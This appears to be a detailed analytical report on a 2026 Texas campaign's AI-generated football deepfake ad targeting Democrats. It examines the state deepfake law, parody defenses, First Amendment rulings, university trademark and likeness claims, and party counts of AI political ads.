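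None of this would have protected the football ad, because it also attacked Goodwin and Hinojosa, and adding a federal candidate doesn't make a deepfake of a state candidate legal. A prosecutor needs to show intent to injure one candidate or to influence one election, and Patrick's own race was the obvious choice. The Talarico scene might even have been usable as evidence, because the definition of a deepfake requires "a real person," not necessarily a candidate, and the caption on X tied the other two Democrats to Goodwin by calling them her "socialist squad."

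### What officials did with the complaint

There are no public reports that the sheriff's office investigated the complaint, passed it to another agency or rejected it. There are also no reports that a prosecutor charged Patrick or a member of his campaign, or announced a decision not to. This lack of reported action is weak evidence about the complaint's merits, because Texas law directs cases like this away from Travis County.

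Most criminal trials in Texas take place in the county where the crime happened, but the Texas Legislature placed trials for campaign offenses in the defendant's county of residence. Patrick represented a Houston-area district in the state Senate before becoming lieutenant governor, so a trial would probably have taken place outside Austin.

Starting with the sheriff was also unusual. Before 2015, a public integrity unit in Travis County investigated state officials (The Texas Tribune, 2015). The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1690* ended that arrangement and set up a public integrity unit in the Texas Rangers, a state investigative force. The Rangers unit's remit includes campaign offenses connected with a race for state office, the kind of offense Goodwin alleged.

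The change was partly a response to complaints like hers, in which a Democrat asks officials in a heavily Democratic county to pursue a Republican. Supporters wanted the Rangers to investigate and prosecutors in the official's home county to take over, according to the House Research Organization's *HB 1690*, an analysis for members of the Texas House. They thought this could ease concerns that politics had influenced prominent cases in Travis County. However, an official's home county may be just as partisan in the other direction.

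Public.Law's *Tex. Election Code Section 273.001* requires a county or district attorney to investigate when at least two registered voters from the area of an election submit affidavits alleging a crime connected with it. Goodwin submitted only one affidavit, as far as anyone has reported, and gave it to a sheriff. If a second voter had also submitted one, and both had gone to a county or district attorney with jurisdiction, that prosecutor would have had to investigate.

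For an election covering more than one county, voters may take their affidavits to the state attorney general, who must then investigate. In September 2026 the attorney general was Ken Paxton, who was running against Talarico for the Senate and sponsored an AI attack ad that year.

Prosecutors generally have two years to bring a Class A misdemeanor charge in Texas, so a charge over the videos remains possible until September 2028.

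## Whether the ad was parody or deception

The football ad was mostly parody. Few viewers probably believed that Goodwin had called for a happiness tax at a Longhorns game, though the ad may have misled some about what she would tax. American free-speech law strongly protects jokes about politicians, and federal judges have ruled against election-deepfake laws in California and Montana. No court has issued a reported decision on whether the Texas deepfake law is constitutional.

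### The campaign's defense

Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, defended the videos to the New York Times as "an obvious parody produced to entertain." According to Leggio, he added, "No reasonable person could view it any other way."

Calling the ad parody is mostly right. It imitates three politicians to mock them, and exaggerates what Republicans say about them to the point of silliness.

Describing the ad as entertainment leaves out its political purpose. Patrick's campaign sponsored it during his race against Goodwin, and the caption on X warned Texans about her "failed playbook." But an ad can both entertain and attack an opponent, and seeking votes doesn't remove parody's legal protection.

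The defense depends mainly on the claim about reasonable viewers. The 2019 law requires intent to deceive, and a campaign that makes a joke everyone will recognize can hardly have that intent. But a video that fools only careless viewers could still be intended to deceive them. The campaign also did little to make the joke unmistakable. No press account mentions the word "parody" in the ad or its caption, and Blakemore's first reported use of the word came after Goodwin's complaint.

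Other campaigns used the same defense that year. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* reports that New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican gubernatorial campaign's AI ad for allegedly lacking a required label, and that the Republican called the ad satire. Many states have looser rules for clearly satirical material, so campaigns there have a legal reason to call an ad a joke.

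Goodwin told the San Antonio Current that Patrick's ads make it hard for viewers to tell fact from fiction. Amy Kristin Sanders, a professor of media law at Penn State, made a similar point about Texas's AI ads in general, saying in *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026) that they disturb people's "traditional sense of what they can trust." This argument applies better to AI ads as a group than to the football ad. A voter who sees dozens of fakes may lose track of what is real even if each one is a joke, but that doesn't show that Patrick's campaign wanted anyone to believe this one, and no one has reported a viewer who did.

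People disagree partly because "deceptive" can mean that the footage looks real, that the event it shows could have happened, or that viewers end up with a false belief about a candidate's positions. A lifelike video of a senator riding a dinosaur is deceptive only in the first sense, and a crude cartoon that misstates the senator's voting record only in the third.

### The scenes one by one

Press accounts don't describe how lifelike the footage was, but the likenesses were good enough for Goodwin to swear that the "person" in the video appeared to be her. That largely leaves open whether the ad was parody or deception, because parody often needs a good imitation. The satirical newspaper The Onion argued in a 2022 brief to the U.S. Supreme Court that "for parody to work, it has to plausibly mimic the original." The scenes differ more in what happens in them.

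**Goodwin at the Longhorns game.** A candidate might go to a football game, but she would not plausibly want the crowd to chant "taxes." The happiness tax and the "nostalgia surcharge" also show that the list is a joke. The soda tax is more believable because such taxes exist. A viewer could dismiss the happiness tax and still conclude that Goodwin wanted to tax soda, or at least to raise taxes.

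It is unclear whether that conclusion would be wrong. None of the coverage of the ad identifies a tax Goodwin had proposed on soda, brisket or anything else in the scene, and neither do Blakemore's published comments. If Goodwin had proposed no such tax, the scene gave a false impression of her record. But the broader message, that a Democrat would raise taxes, is a prediction of the kind candidates routinely make about each other, and fact-checkers and courts can't easily call a prediction false.

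The scene of Hinojosa at Texas Tech is the least believable, since nobody needs a permit to make a hand gesture. Viewers might still infer that she wanted to bring back the state's old handgun-license requirement. Many Democrats opposed dropping the requirement, so the inference could well be true, but the accounts of the ad don't include her position.

The scene of Talarico at the A&M game could most easily pass for real. People do eat tofu, stay in their seats and complain about gendered language, and Talarico had made real remarks about biological sex and God. Axios reported that Ken Paxton's campaign had an AI-generated Talarico deliver some of those remarks in another ad, with some of the wording changed. Someone who had seen that ad might find "so gendered" believable too. In the full football ad, two jokes that are more obvious come before this scene and make the tone clear, so a clip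 of the scene alone would be easier to misread.

Blakemore's claim that no reasonable person could be fooled is strongest for Hinojosa and weakest for Talarico. Its weakness for Talarico doesn't help Goodwin much, because her affidavit was about her own likeness.

### What free-speech law protects

The leading case on parody of public figures is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler, a pornographic magazine, had printed a fake liqueur ad in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described having drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom said it was a parody and not to be taken seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the ad as describing actual events, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

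The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award. It held that to win damages for emotional distress over such a publication, a public figure must show that it contains a false statement of fact and that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The justices reasoned that juries could otherwise punish political cartoonists for being offensive.

Hustler Magazine v. Falwell helps Patrick's campaign, since the brisket tax in his ad is much milder than what Hustler printed. But the decision protected a parody that no reasonable person would take as fact, so it doesn't settle whether a realistic video that fools people is also protected. Hustler's parody also had a disclaimer, which Patrick's football ad apparently lacked.

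In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), a prosecutor and a judge sued the Dallas Observer over a satirical article that falsely described them jailing a six-year-old girl for a book report. Some readers believed it. The Texas Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper, explaining that the test is whether a reasonable reader could understand the piece as stating actual facts, not whether some readers did. Blakemore's phrase "no reasonable person" closely matches that test. But *Isaacks* was a libel case, while the 2019 law depends on what the video's creator intended.

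Deliberate lies also get some protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, and most of the justices rejected the idea that the government may punish a statement just because it is false. The government may still punish particular kinds of harmful falsehood, such as fraud and defamation. Much of the litigation over election deepfakes is about whether they are close enough to those categories for the government to punish them.

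### California's law

Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos under the name Mr. Reagan, made a fake campaign ad in 2024 that used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, singled it out as the kind of video a new state law would forbid. Kohls sued, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later joined the case.

The law, AB 2839, banned "materially deceptive" audio and video of candidates that was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or chances of winning. Material counted as deceptive if it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record." Satire was legal only if labeled as manipulated for satire or parody. Anyone who received a banned video could sue.

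Federal judge Mendez (2025) ruled in *Kohls v. Bonta* that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. The judge applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass, which required the state to show that it was pursuing a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. The test applied partly because the law punished only fakes that hurt a candidate, not flattering ones.

Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, and cited robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary that allegedly used a fake Joe Biden to discourage people from voting. But he found that California had other ways to protect elections. Candidates could already sue for defamation, and others could respond to a fake with fact-checks or speech of their own. The state could also have written a narrower law, such as one limited to lies about when and where to vote. Mendez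 also found the law too vague, noting that the state's lawyer wouldn't say whether it covered the Harris video.

The part on parody is most relevant to Patrick's ad. California argued that the law didn't cover real parody, because parody doesn't look authentic. Mendez disagreed, finding that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. He still ruled for the parodists and held that the required notice "would kill the joke." The notice would often have filled the whole screen.

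On that reasoning, Patrick's campaign could fail to show that its parody was obvious and still have a good free-speech defense. But the comparison is limited because Mendez stressed the creative work of humorists, while the football ad came from a candidate's campaign, which already had to put a sponsor line on it. The order blocking California from enforcing the law also protects only the people and companies that sued.

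Earlier the same month, Mendez ruled against a companion law, AB 2655, which required social media platforms to remove political deepfakes that users reported close to an election. Legal Newsline reported that Mendez didn't decide the First Amendment arguments in that case, so the ruling is less relevant to parody.

### Minnesota and Montana

Minnesota's law resembles the Texas one more closely, because it is also a criminal ban tied to the election calendar. It prohibits sharing a deepfake without the depicted person's consent within 90 days before an election, according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The ban applies if the person sharing it knows or reasonably should know that it is a deepfake, and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the election. The material must be realistic enough for a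 reasonable person to believe, but unlike the Texas law, Minnesota's doesn't require intent to deceive.

Kohls challenged this law too, along with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had reposted the Harris video. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block the law while the case continued, without deciding whether it was constitutional. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), Franson undercut the claim of urgency by waiting 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction.

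Kohls instead lost for lack of standing, because the judges held that the law didn't cover a video whose title called it a parody. His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was in the title but not in the video, and that the ban depends only on how realistic the video is. In March, they asked the full court to rehear the case. Their point about the title is fair, since anyone can download a video and repost it without its title. But even the court's generous reading would do little to protect the football ad, because Patrick's campaign apparently didn't call it a parody when posting it.

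X has its own case against Minnesota. In December 2025, federal judge Laura Provinzino rejected its argument that a federal law protecting online platforms overrides the state ban. The ruling didn't address X's First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Minnesota's attorney general has since asked the court to dismiss X's amended lawsuit, arguing that the company faces no credible threat of prosecution.

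Opponents of these laws had a clearer win in Montana in September 2026, around the time of Goodwin's complaint. U.S. District Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political committee accused of breaking the state's new deepfake law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). She blocked the law, which banned undisclosed AI in political ads, on free-speech grounds (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*). The decision doesn't bind Texas courts, but it suggests that a label requirement like the one in House Bill 366 could face a serious challenge, even though such a rule restricts less speech than a ban.

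In most of these cases, people sued to stop a law, so there is little evidence of how judges would treat an actual deepfake prosecution. Michigan Public reported that Michigan's labeling law had led to only one case by July 2026, a lawsuit by a state Senate candidate over being wrongly portrayed.

### Whether the Texas law would survive

The closest Texas precedent involves another part of the same section of the Election Code. Prosecutors charged John Morgan Stafford, a Democratic activist in Plano, under section 255.004(b), accusing him of sending text messages that appeared to come from a Republican or conservative campaign. That subsection made it a crime to misrepresent the "true source" of a campaign communication with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election.

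In September 2024 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest court for criminal cases, struck down that subsection in *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford*, with only one of the nine judges dissenting. The majority opinion (McClure, 2024) doesn't mention the deepfake provision, so that provision remains in force, but much of the opinion's reasoning could apply to it.

McClure wrote that influencing elections is "the essence of political speech," so requiring intent to injure a candidate or influence the result excludes almost nothing. The deepfake provision states its intent requirement in the same words. McClure also objected that the subsection didn't require the misrepresentation to be material, meaning important enough to matter to voters. The deepfake provision doesn't require this either, so on its face it could cover a fake of Goodwin cheering for a rival team. And McClure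 thought people who share political opinions shouldn't depend on the "sense of humor, kindness, or leniency of prosecutors."

Texas could argue that its law punishes only people who mean to deceive, but Mendez rejected a similar argument from California. Relying on *Alvarez*, he reasoned that intent to deceive voters isn't enough to remove First Amendment protection. Fraud normally also requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result, and the Texas law requires neither.

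The best argument for the law is that it is much narrower than the subsection the court struck down. McClure's main complaint was that the "true source" rule covered truthful messages. The deepfake provision covers only fabricated events and requires intent to deceive. Keller's concurrence in *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford* (2024), which three other judges joined, suggested that the "true source" rule might have avoided serious problems if it had covered only people who "assert as fact" that a message came from someone else. Requiring intent to deceive similarly excludes parodists, since they aren't asserting the joke as fact.

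The short window also helps justify the Texas law. The usual remedy for a false statement is a true one, but a candidate has little time to answer a convincing fake in the last days of a race. McClure conceded that counterspeech might not have been an adequate alternative even to the "true source" rule. The Texas law also avoids some of the mistakes in California's. It doesn't let every viewer sue or force parodists to add a notice, and it covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones because it applies to attempts to influence the result in either direction.

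Yeary (2024), the lone dissenter in *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford*, wrote that courts should read a law narrowly if that will save it from being struck down, and that deliberately misleading voters about who sent a message is arguably a kind of fraud, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. The same argument applies quite well to a realistic fake confession released just before an election.

The deepfake provision is easier to defend than either the "true source" rule or California's law, but a court could still strike it down, partly because the state would have to justify it. A prosecution over the football ad would be a poor test of whether the law is constitutional, because a judge could dismiss the case without deciding that question, either because the ad ran too early or for lack of intent to deceive. Even Yeary distinguished fraud from a false attribution made for "comic effect,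 ridicule, or mockery."

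## Permission to use university brands and candidates' likenesses

Neither Patrick's campaign nor the three universities in the football ad have said whether the campaign had permission to use their symbols. Texas A&M's rules prohibit political campaigns from using its marks, and Texas Tech's require written permission. But breaking a university's rules doesn't by itself infringe its trademarks, and a trademark suit over the ad would probably have failed. The three Democrats would have had an even weaker case over the use of their likenesses.

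### The marks and the rules

Whitford (2026) reports in *Texas Lt. Gov. Features 3 Texas Universities in AI-Generated Political Ad* that the ad used the schools' logos, slogans, mascots and stadiums. Whitford also mentions a joke missing from the other accounts, in which the fake Talarico wonders whether anyone asked for the 12th Man's pronouns.

| University | Traditions in the ad | Rule on political use |
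|---|---|---|
| University of Texas | A Longhorns game, the "Texas" chant | University of Texas System guidance bars logos and trademarks from political ads |
| Texas Tech | The Masked Rider, "Guns Up" | Written permission required |
| Texas A&M | The 12th Man | Prohibited |

The University of Texas at Austin (UT) claims rights in much of what a Longhorns scene would show. Its *Protected Marks* lists the Longhorn silhouette, the "Hook 'em" hand sign and the word "Texas," which the simulated crowd chants.

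UT's own rules on politics are the least clear of the three. Priest reported that the university doesn't let unlicensed advertisers use the silhouette or the hand sign. The University of Texas at Austin's *Use Restrictions* lists that rule under congratulatory ads, such as a local bank wishing the team luck, and doesn't mention campaigns. The wider UT System's guidance is more direct, barring logos and trademarks from campaign materials and political advertising, according to UTHealth Houston's *UT System guidance on political activities and campus use* (2025).

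At UT San Antonio, another campus in the system, a notice to employees titled *Political Activities and Institutional Guidelines* (2025) also banned filming political ads on campus. A campaign can easily avoid a filming ban by using AI to generate a stadium instead of filming in a real one.

Under Texas Tech University's *OP 72.23* (2021), nobody may use the school's trademarks "in conjunction with a candidate for political office" without written permission from the director who handles licensing. Tech has registered the words "Guns Up" with the federal government and several Masked Rider designs with the state. Its list of registered marks doesn't include the hand gesture, so parts of the scene may have evoked Tech without copying a listed mark.

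A&M has the strictest rules. Priest reported that it prohibits the use of its symbols, uniforms, landmarks and athletics to "promote or support" candidates. The Texas A&M University System's *Political Campaign Events in Facilities* bans the use of any member school's marks "in association with any partisan political activity," except by recognized groups of students, faculty or staff. Patrick's campaign could have argued that the A&M scene only mocks Talarico, but that argument would be weaker under the system's broader wording.

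### Unanswered questions

Priest repeatedly asked the universities whether Patrick had permission, whether their employees or resources had helped make the ad, and whether they would ask the campaign to take it down. None of them answered. The campaign didn't respond to questions about permission either.

Terry Canales, a Democratic state representative from Edinburg, asked the three university presidents similar questions. He wanted them to seek the ad's removal if they hadn't authorized it. His chief of staff said someone at A&M promptly replied that officials would look into it, while UT and Texas Tech hadn't responded by Friday, September 11.

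Goodwin told the San Antonio Current that her Democratic colleagues had told UT that Patrick had used its brand without written consent. She may have meant Canales's inquiry or a separate one. Her statement is the only public claim that consent was missing. It is probably right, since permission would have been hard to reconcile with the UT System's guidance, but neither UT nor the campaign has confirmed it.

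No one has reported what A&M's officials found or that any of the schools asked for the ad's removal. When the videos disappeared from X on September 20, Leggio linked the removal to Goodwin's criminal complaint and did not mention a request from a university.

### Why breaking a policy isn't enough

A university can discipline an employee who breaks its trademark policy, or cancel the license of a company that sells its T-shirts, but it can't enforce the policy against an outside campaign that never agreed to it. To force Patrick's campaign to do anything, a university would have needed a claim under trademark law.

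The schools' wording reflects this limit. On its *Do's & Don'ts* page, Texas A&M calls political use of its marks "a violation of university rules" but doesn't call it illegal. Texas Tech warns in its policy only that unauthorized use "may violate federal and/or state laws." It also mentions jail time, but trademark crimes mostly involve counterfeit goods.

Texas Southern University, a public university in Houston, says on its trademark page that unauthorized use of a school's trademark may violate the school's rights if it is likely to confuse consumers about who made, sponsored or endorsed something, or to dilute the mark. Dilution means weakening a famous mark's distinctiveness or damaging its reputation, even when nobody is confused.

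A&M and UT enforce their trademarks. In May 2026 the A&M System sent a cease-and-desist letter to a Muslim education organization in North Texas that called itself "TexAM University." Chancellor Glenn Hegar cited a "responsibility to protect the name and trademarks," The Gilmer Mirror reported. In July UT sued Staples Street Meat Market in Corpus Christi. Strayer (2026) reported in *University of Texas sues Corpus Christi meat market over longhorn logo* that UT objected to the market's orange color scheme as well as its logo.

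A&M has defended "12th Man" against professional football teams too. It sued the Indianapolis Colts over the phrase in 2015, and the team agreed to stop using it in a settlement the next year, according to Intellectual Property News' *Indianapolis Colts*. The Seattle Seahawks instead paid to license the phrase, originally for $100,000 followed by $5,000 a year, according to theScore's *Texas A&M, Seahawks reach licensing agreement over '12th Man'*.

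These cases show that the schools watch their marks closely, but they are poor guides to the football ad. The meat market, the football teams and the education organization all used a university's mark, or something close to it, to identify or promote themselves, while Patrick's campaign used the marks as background for jokes about its opponents.

### Whether viewers would see an endorsement

In an infringement suit, a court would mainly ask whether an appreciable number of viewers were likely to think UT, Texas Tech or A&M had approved the ad. Judges usually consider how well known the mark is, how closely the defendant copied it, what the defendant intended and whether anyone was actually confused. The first two factors would have favored the universities, because Texans know these symbols and a video generator can reproduce them closely.

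The universities' best precedent is *Board of Supervisors for Louisiana State University v. Smack Apparel* (2008), from the federal appeals court that covers Texas. Four universities sued a company over T-shirts in their school colors with references to their football teams. The shirts didn't carry the schools' logos, but the court found that fans were likely to think the schools had sponsored the shirts.

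However, those shirts competed with licensed shirts that fans could buy in the same stores. The football ad sold nothing, and it named Patrick's campaign as its sponsor. It also used three schools that compete with one another for players, students and state money, so a joint endorsement would be hard to believe. No one has reported a viewer who thought the schools had let a powerful official use their symbols, though some viewers might have assumed it. Even then, permission to appear in an ad isn't quite the same as support for the candidate.

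A court might not reach the question of confusion, because federal trademark law covers the use of marks in connection with goods or services, and judges have disagreed about when political activity counts as a service.

### Political expression and parody

The closest case involving a campaign ad is *MasterCard v. Nader 2000 Primary Committee* (2004). Ralph Nader's presidential campaign had imitated MasterCard's "Priceless" commercials to attack the influence of money on his rivals, listing prices for campaign ads and political promises before calling the truth priceless. A federal judge in New York ruled for Nader, finding that viewers were unlikely to think MasterCard was behind the ad. The dilution claim also failed because the ad was political. The decision doesn't bind a Texas court, but its reasoning fits the football ad well.

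Football imagery has had similar protection outside politics. The University of Alabama sued Daniel Moore, an artist whose paintings of famous moments from its games showed the team's uniforms accurately. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protected the paintings, prints and calendars. A depiction of a team therefore isn't infringement just because it is realistic.

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this kind of protection in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), a dispute over a dog toy shaped like a whiskey bottle. It held that a company gets no special First Amendment test when it uses an imitation of someone else's mark as a brand for its own product. Patrick's campaign wasn't using the Longhorns or Aggies names as its own brand, so this limit probably wouldn't have applied.

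Calling the ad a parody would have helped the campaign less here than in the dispute with Goodwin. Trademark parody usually mocks the owner of the mark, as the dog toy mocked Jack Daniel's, while Patrick's ad mocks Democrats and treats the schools' traditions with affection. The campaign's better defense is that the ad is political speech, because federal dilution law exempts noncommercial use whether or not it is a parody.

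### The universities' dependence on the Senate

As lieutenant governor, Patrick presided over one of the two chambers that write the universities' budgets. Andrew Cates, the election lawyer who had testified about the Phelan mailer, told Priest he would be surprised if the schools asked Patrick to remove the ad, because they had "a lot to lose politically and financially." None of the schools has explained its silence.

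Priest reported that Patrick had repeatedly threatened universities' funding while pushing them to drop policies he called "woke." According to the Dallas Observer, he threatened A&M's funding in 2025 until its president, Mark Welsh, agreed to block a new course. The Texas Tribune reported that pressure from state officials led regents to choose administrators closer to the state's leaders. Its main example is Brandon Creighton, a former Republican state senator who now runs the Texas Tech system.

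State law also bars public universities from spending resources on a candidate and bars their officials from using their authority to influence an election. Cates said the schools' appearance in the ad didn't by itself show a violation, because these limits apply to the universities' own involvement. The limits could apply if a university employee had helped make the ad, but there is no evidence that one did.

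Enforcing trademark rules is also legally risky for a public university, because the First Amendment restricts it in ways that don't apply to a company like MasterCard. In *Gerlich v. Leath* (2017), a federal appeals court held that Iowa State University administrators had engaged in viewpoint discrimination by blocking a student group for marijuana legalization from using school trademarks on T-shirts after political criticism. An outside campaign has a weaker claim to use a university's marks than a student group does, but a Texas university that objected to Patrick's ad would still have needed to treat a Democrat's ad the same way.

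### The candidates' rights in their likenesses

Texas has a statute that gives people property rights in their name, voice and likeness, but it applies only after they die. Living people have to rely on a claim that judges developed, called misappropriation of name or likeness. A federal appeals court set out its elements in *Matthews v. Wozencraft* (1994):

- The defendant took the plaintiff's name or likeness for the value associated with it, and not incidentally or for a newsworthy purpose.
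- Someone could identify the plaintiff from the publication.
- The defendant gained some advantage or benefit.

Goodwin could easily have shown that viewers recognized her, and Patrick's campaign plainly hoped to benefit. Her main obstacle would have been showing that the ad used her likeness for its value. The claim is meant for cases such as unauthorized celebrity endorsements, in which an advertiser profits from someone's popularity, but the football ad used Goodwin's face to identify the person it was criticizing. In *Matthews*, a former undercover officer lost a suit against his ex-wife over a novel based partly on their lives, and the judges distinguished the value of a person's name from the events of that person's life.

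Political speech usually falls outside such claims because they would otherwise let candidates block criticism. Attack ads have long used unflattering photographs of opponents without permission, which few opponents would give. AI weakens the comparison because a photograph records something that happened, while the ad shows Goodwin in a scene that never did. But that objection is more about falsehood than lack of permission, since an accurate AI reenactment of her real speeches would use her likeness just as much.

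A digital likeness can sometimes support a legal claim. Sam Keller, a former college quarterback, sued Electronic Arts over a college football video game with a player who matched his build, jersey number and position. A federal appeals court applying California law let the case proceed in 2013, partly because the game recreated Keller doing what had made him famous. Selling fans a game with realistic athletes is very different from mocking a candidate for her supposed views on taxes.

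Texas doesn't recognize false light, a claim that lets people in some other states sue over publicity that gives a highly offensive false impression of them, even if it doesn't damage their reputation. The Texas Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Cain v. Hearst* (1994), reasoning that it largely duplicated defamation without all of defamation's protections for speech. The candidates could still sue for defamation, but the campaign could again argue that no reasonable viewer would take the scenes as fact.

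Suing would also have been financially risky. Texas lets defendants seek early dismissal of suits over speech on public issues, and a plaintiff who loses at that stage must pay the defendant's legal fees. No press account of the ad mentions a civil suit by any of the three Democrats.

### The B-52s' objection to "Love Shack"

The B-52s probably had a stronger claim against John Cornyn's campaign than the universities or the Democrats had against Patrick's. *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns* (Caldwell, 2026) reports that Cornyn's AI ad attacking Ken Paxton was set to a parody of the band's 1989 hit "Love Shack." The band said it hadn't approved this, endorsed neither man, and had demanded that the "tasteless and illegal" use stop immediately. Cornyn's campaign declined to tell Caldwell whether it had responded.

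The difference is copyright, because a copyright owner doesn't have to show that anyone was confused about an endorsement, and changing the words doesn't free a campaign to use the melody. The campaign's main defense would have been fair use, which allows some copying for purposes such as criticism and comment. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), a case about a rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman," the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a parody has a better claim to borrow from a song when it comments on that song. Cornyn's ad was about Paxton's conduct, so the campaign had less reason to use "Love Shack" in particular.

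Politicians have lost similar cases. Chuck DeVore, a Republican running for the U.S. Senate in California, rewrote two of Don Henley's songs to mock Democrats, and a federal judge rejected his fair-use defense in 2010. But the judge rejected Henley's claim that the videos falsely implied his endorsement. That claim is closer to what the Texas universities would have had to prove.

Copyright owners can also act quickly during a campaign, because federal law protects online platforms from liability if they promptly remove material after a valid copyright notice. If the person who posted it objects, the platform generally waits at least 10 business days before restoring it, which can be much of the time left in a race. Federal law provides no equivalent procedure for trademark owners or candidates depicted in political ads.

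## The claim that Republicans turned to AI attack ads as polls tightened

Republicans used AI in their ads far more than Democrats did in 2026, but Texas Republicans were already using it in the primaries. Most polls of the lieutenant governor's race had barely moved when Patrick posted the football ad, and the race tightened more clearly afterward. The polls may help explain why he attacked Goodwin, but they are a poor explanation for his use of AI.

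### Who made the claim

The San Antonio Current wrote that Patrick and Paxton had "resorted to" AI while facing "increasingly tight polling and an apparent inability to make dirt stick." Goodwin told the paper that the fake images and invented statements showed that Patrick's campaign was desperate. JT Ennis, Talarico's spokesman, said Paxton and his backers "can't rely on facts to win this race."

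Goodwin and Ennis had an obvious interest in saying so, and Democrats had been making the claim for months. Ennis made almost the same comment about a different set of AI ads in June. In August, Max Flugrath, a Democratic strategist, called another AI ad "desperate."

The part about dirt fits Talarico better than Goodwin. Republicans had been attacking him with AI since before the March primary, and he was still ahead in most polls. Patrick didn't name Goodwin in an ad until late August, so there had been little time for his attacks on her to fail.

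### AI ads in Texas, January to September

In the Republican Senate primary, the candidates used AI largely against one another. The Texas Tribune (2026) reviewed five months of Facebook and YouTube ads from high-profile Texas races. It found that in mid-January Paxton, who was challenging Senator John Cornyn for the nomination, posted the video of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett. On January 21 Cornyn posted a video mocking Wesley Hunt, a congressman also in the race, as a "show dog." This is apparently the ad Shamy describes, in which a fake Hunt parades a tiny Pomeranian and the tagline is "That dog don't hunt."

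Cornyn's campaign answered the dancing video with the "Love Shack" ad that the B-52s objected to. Cornyn also used AI against Democrats. The Texas Tribune described a series of images and videos that turned Talarico into "Taxula," a fanged vampire clutching a tax bill. Among less prominent candidates, Kat Wall, a Republican running for the Texas House, used deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to present the Republican incumbent, Angelia Orr, as an ally of foreign adversaries.

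The NRSC, the Senate Republicans' campaign arm, released its Talarico video on March 11, eight days after he won the Democratic primary and more than two months before Republicans chose his opponent. The video ran for nearly 90 seconds. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026), the fake Talarico read posts the real one had written before running for the Senate, including "in my faith, God is nonbinary."

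In June, Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads about Talarico over several days. They included the song, the street preacher, and one that showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border for a cheering group of men with guns. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, traced the mat to Talarico's remark that the border should have a giant welcome mat "and a lock on the door," but the ad left out the lock.

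The six ads had appeared on Facebook users' screens about 1.4 million times by June 22. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that the group paid six figures for the campaign built around the song. On June 9, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, posted an image of what looked like a female version of Talarico. Google's AI tool Gemini identified most or all of the image as generated or edited by Google AI. Patrick began posting his own AI ads in June.

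The August ad came from the American Principles Project, a conservative group supporting Paxton. It opens with a girl picking petals off a flower, then cuts to the same girl in a hospital bed with an oxygen mask. The doctor who tells her to "keep counting" turns out to be Talarico. Raw Story's *‘Jail time’ calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026) noted the resemblance to Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" ad, in which a girl's counting leads into a nuclear explosion. Talarico had said in June that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors, so the ad implied a position he had publicly rejected.

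Paxton's ad "King James," which shows a fake Bible reading, came out within days of the football ad to coincide with a Republican convention in Dallas. In it, the fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and says, "In the beginning, God was nonbinary."

Paxton had been using AI against opponents since January and Patrick since June. Patrick first used it against Goodwin in September.

Democrats also used AI, though usually in other ways. In December 2025 Crockett, who was running against Talarico in the Democratic Senate primary, posted a cartoonish video in which a baby version of her accuses a baby Donald Trump of rigging Texas elections. Her February 8 ad ended with her in front of an enormous crowd. Gemini identified the crowd as made with Google's AI. Her campaign said the ad took "hundreds of hours of real craft" but didn't say whether the crowd was real.

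That crowd was arguably more deceptive than the happiness tax, since nothing about it signals a joke and voters may treat crowd size as a sign of support. But it made Crockett look good and didn't fabricate an opponent's words. Reuters found that California Governor Gavin Newsom was the most prominent user of AI video among Democrats nationally, often using deepfakes to mock Trump. A Maryland ad by Harry Dunn, a Democratic candidate for the U.S. House, had only a brief AI shot of men in suits marked "Crypto" and "AIPAC," according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*.

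### Counts by party

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group at Wesleyan University, has tracked how many AI ads each side ran nationwide. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) gave the first count in May, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) updated the count on September 4, the day before Patrick posted the football ad. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported the October figures.

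| Count published | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 11% |
| October 15 (ads through October 11) | 220 | More than $137 million | 81% | 12% |

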